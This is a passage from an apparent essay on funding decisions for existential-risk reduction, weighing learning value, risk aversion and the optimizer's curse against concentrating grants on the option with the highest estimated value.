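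Spreading money can also help a funder learn, because one who pays only for fellowships will never find out how well they judge policy groups. But the funder has to check the results to learn from them, and small grants to many kinds of work take up grantmakers' time. A trial grant in a new area makes sense when its result could change where the next few million dollars go.

Risk aversion is a weaker reason to split the money. If each option has an independent 60 percent chance of achieving nothing, splitting the money equally among all three reduces the chance of total failure from 60 percent to 22 percent. But with the values from the worked comparison and constant returns, it also lowers the expected result from 2.0 to 1.7 microdooms averted. A donor who cares only about reducing existential risk should therefore not split the money, because averting two microdooms does twice as much good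 as averting one, whoever averts them.

Doubt about the estimates is a better reason for caution. Alexander Berger wrote in a comment on *The best cause will disappoint you* that the optimizer's curse is also an issue for Coefficient Giving, and one of many reasons he finds "worldview diversification" attractive. This means dividing a budget among several moral and empirical outlooks instead of backing only the one with the highest estimate. A funder whose estimates are wrong by large factors loses little by splitting money between options that look about equally good, and avoids putting everything into the one it has overestimated the most. But if one option still looks ten times better after a sensible adjustment and a second opinion, splitting the money equally would sacrifice most of the money's value.
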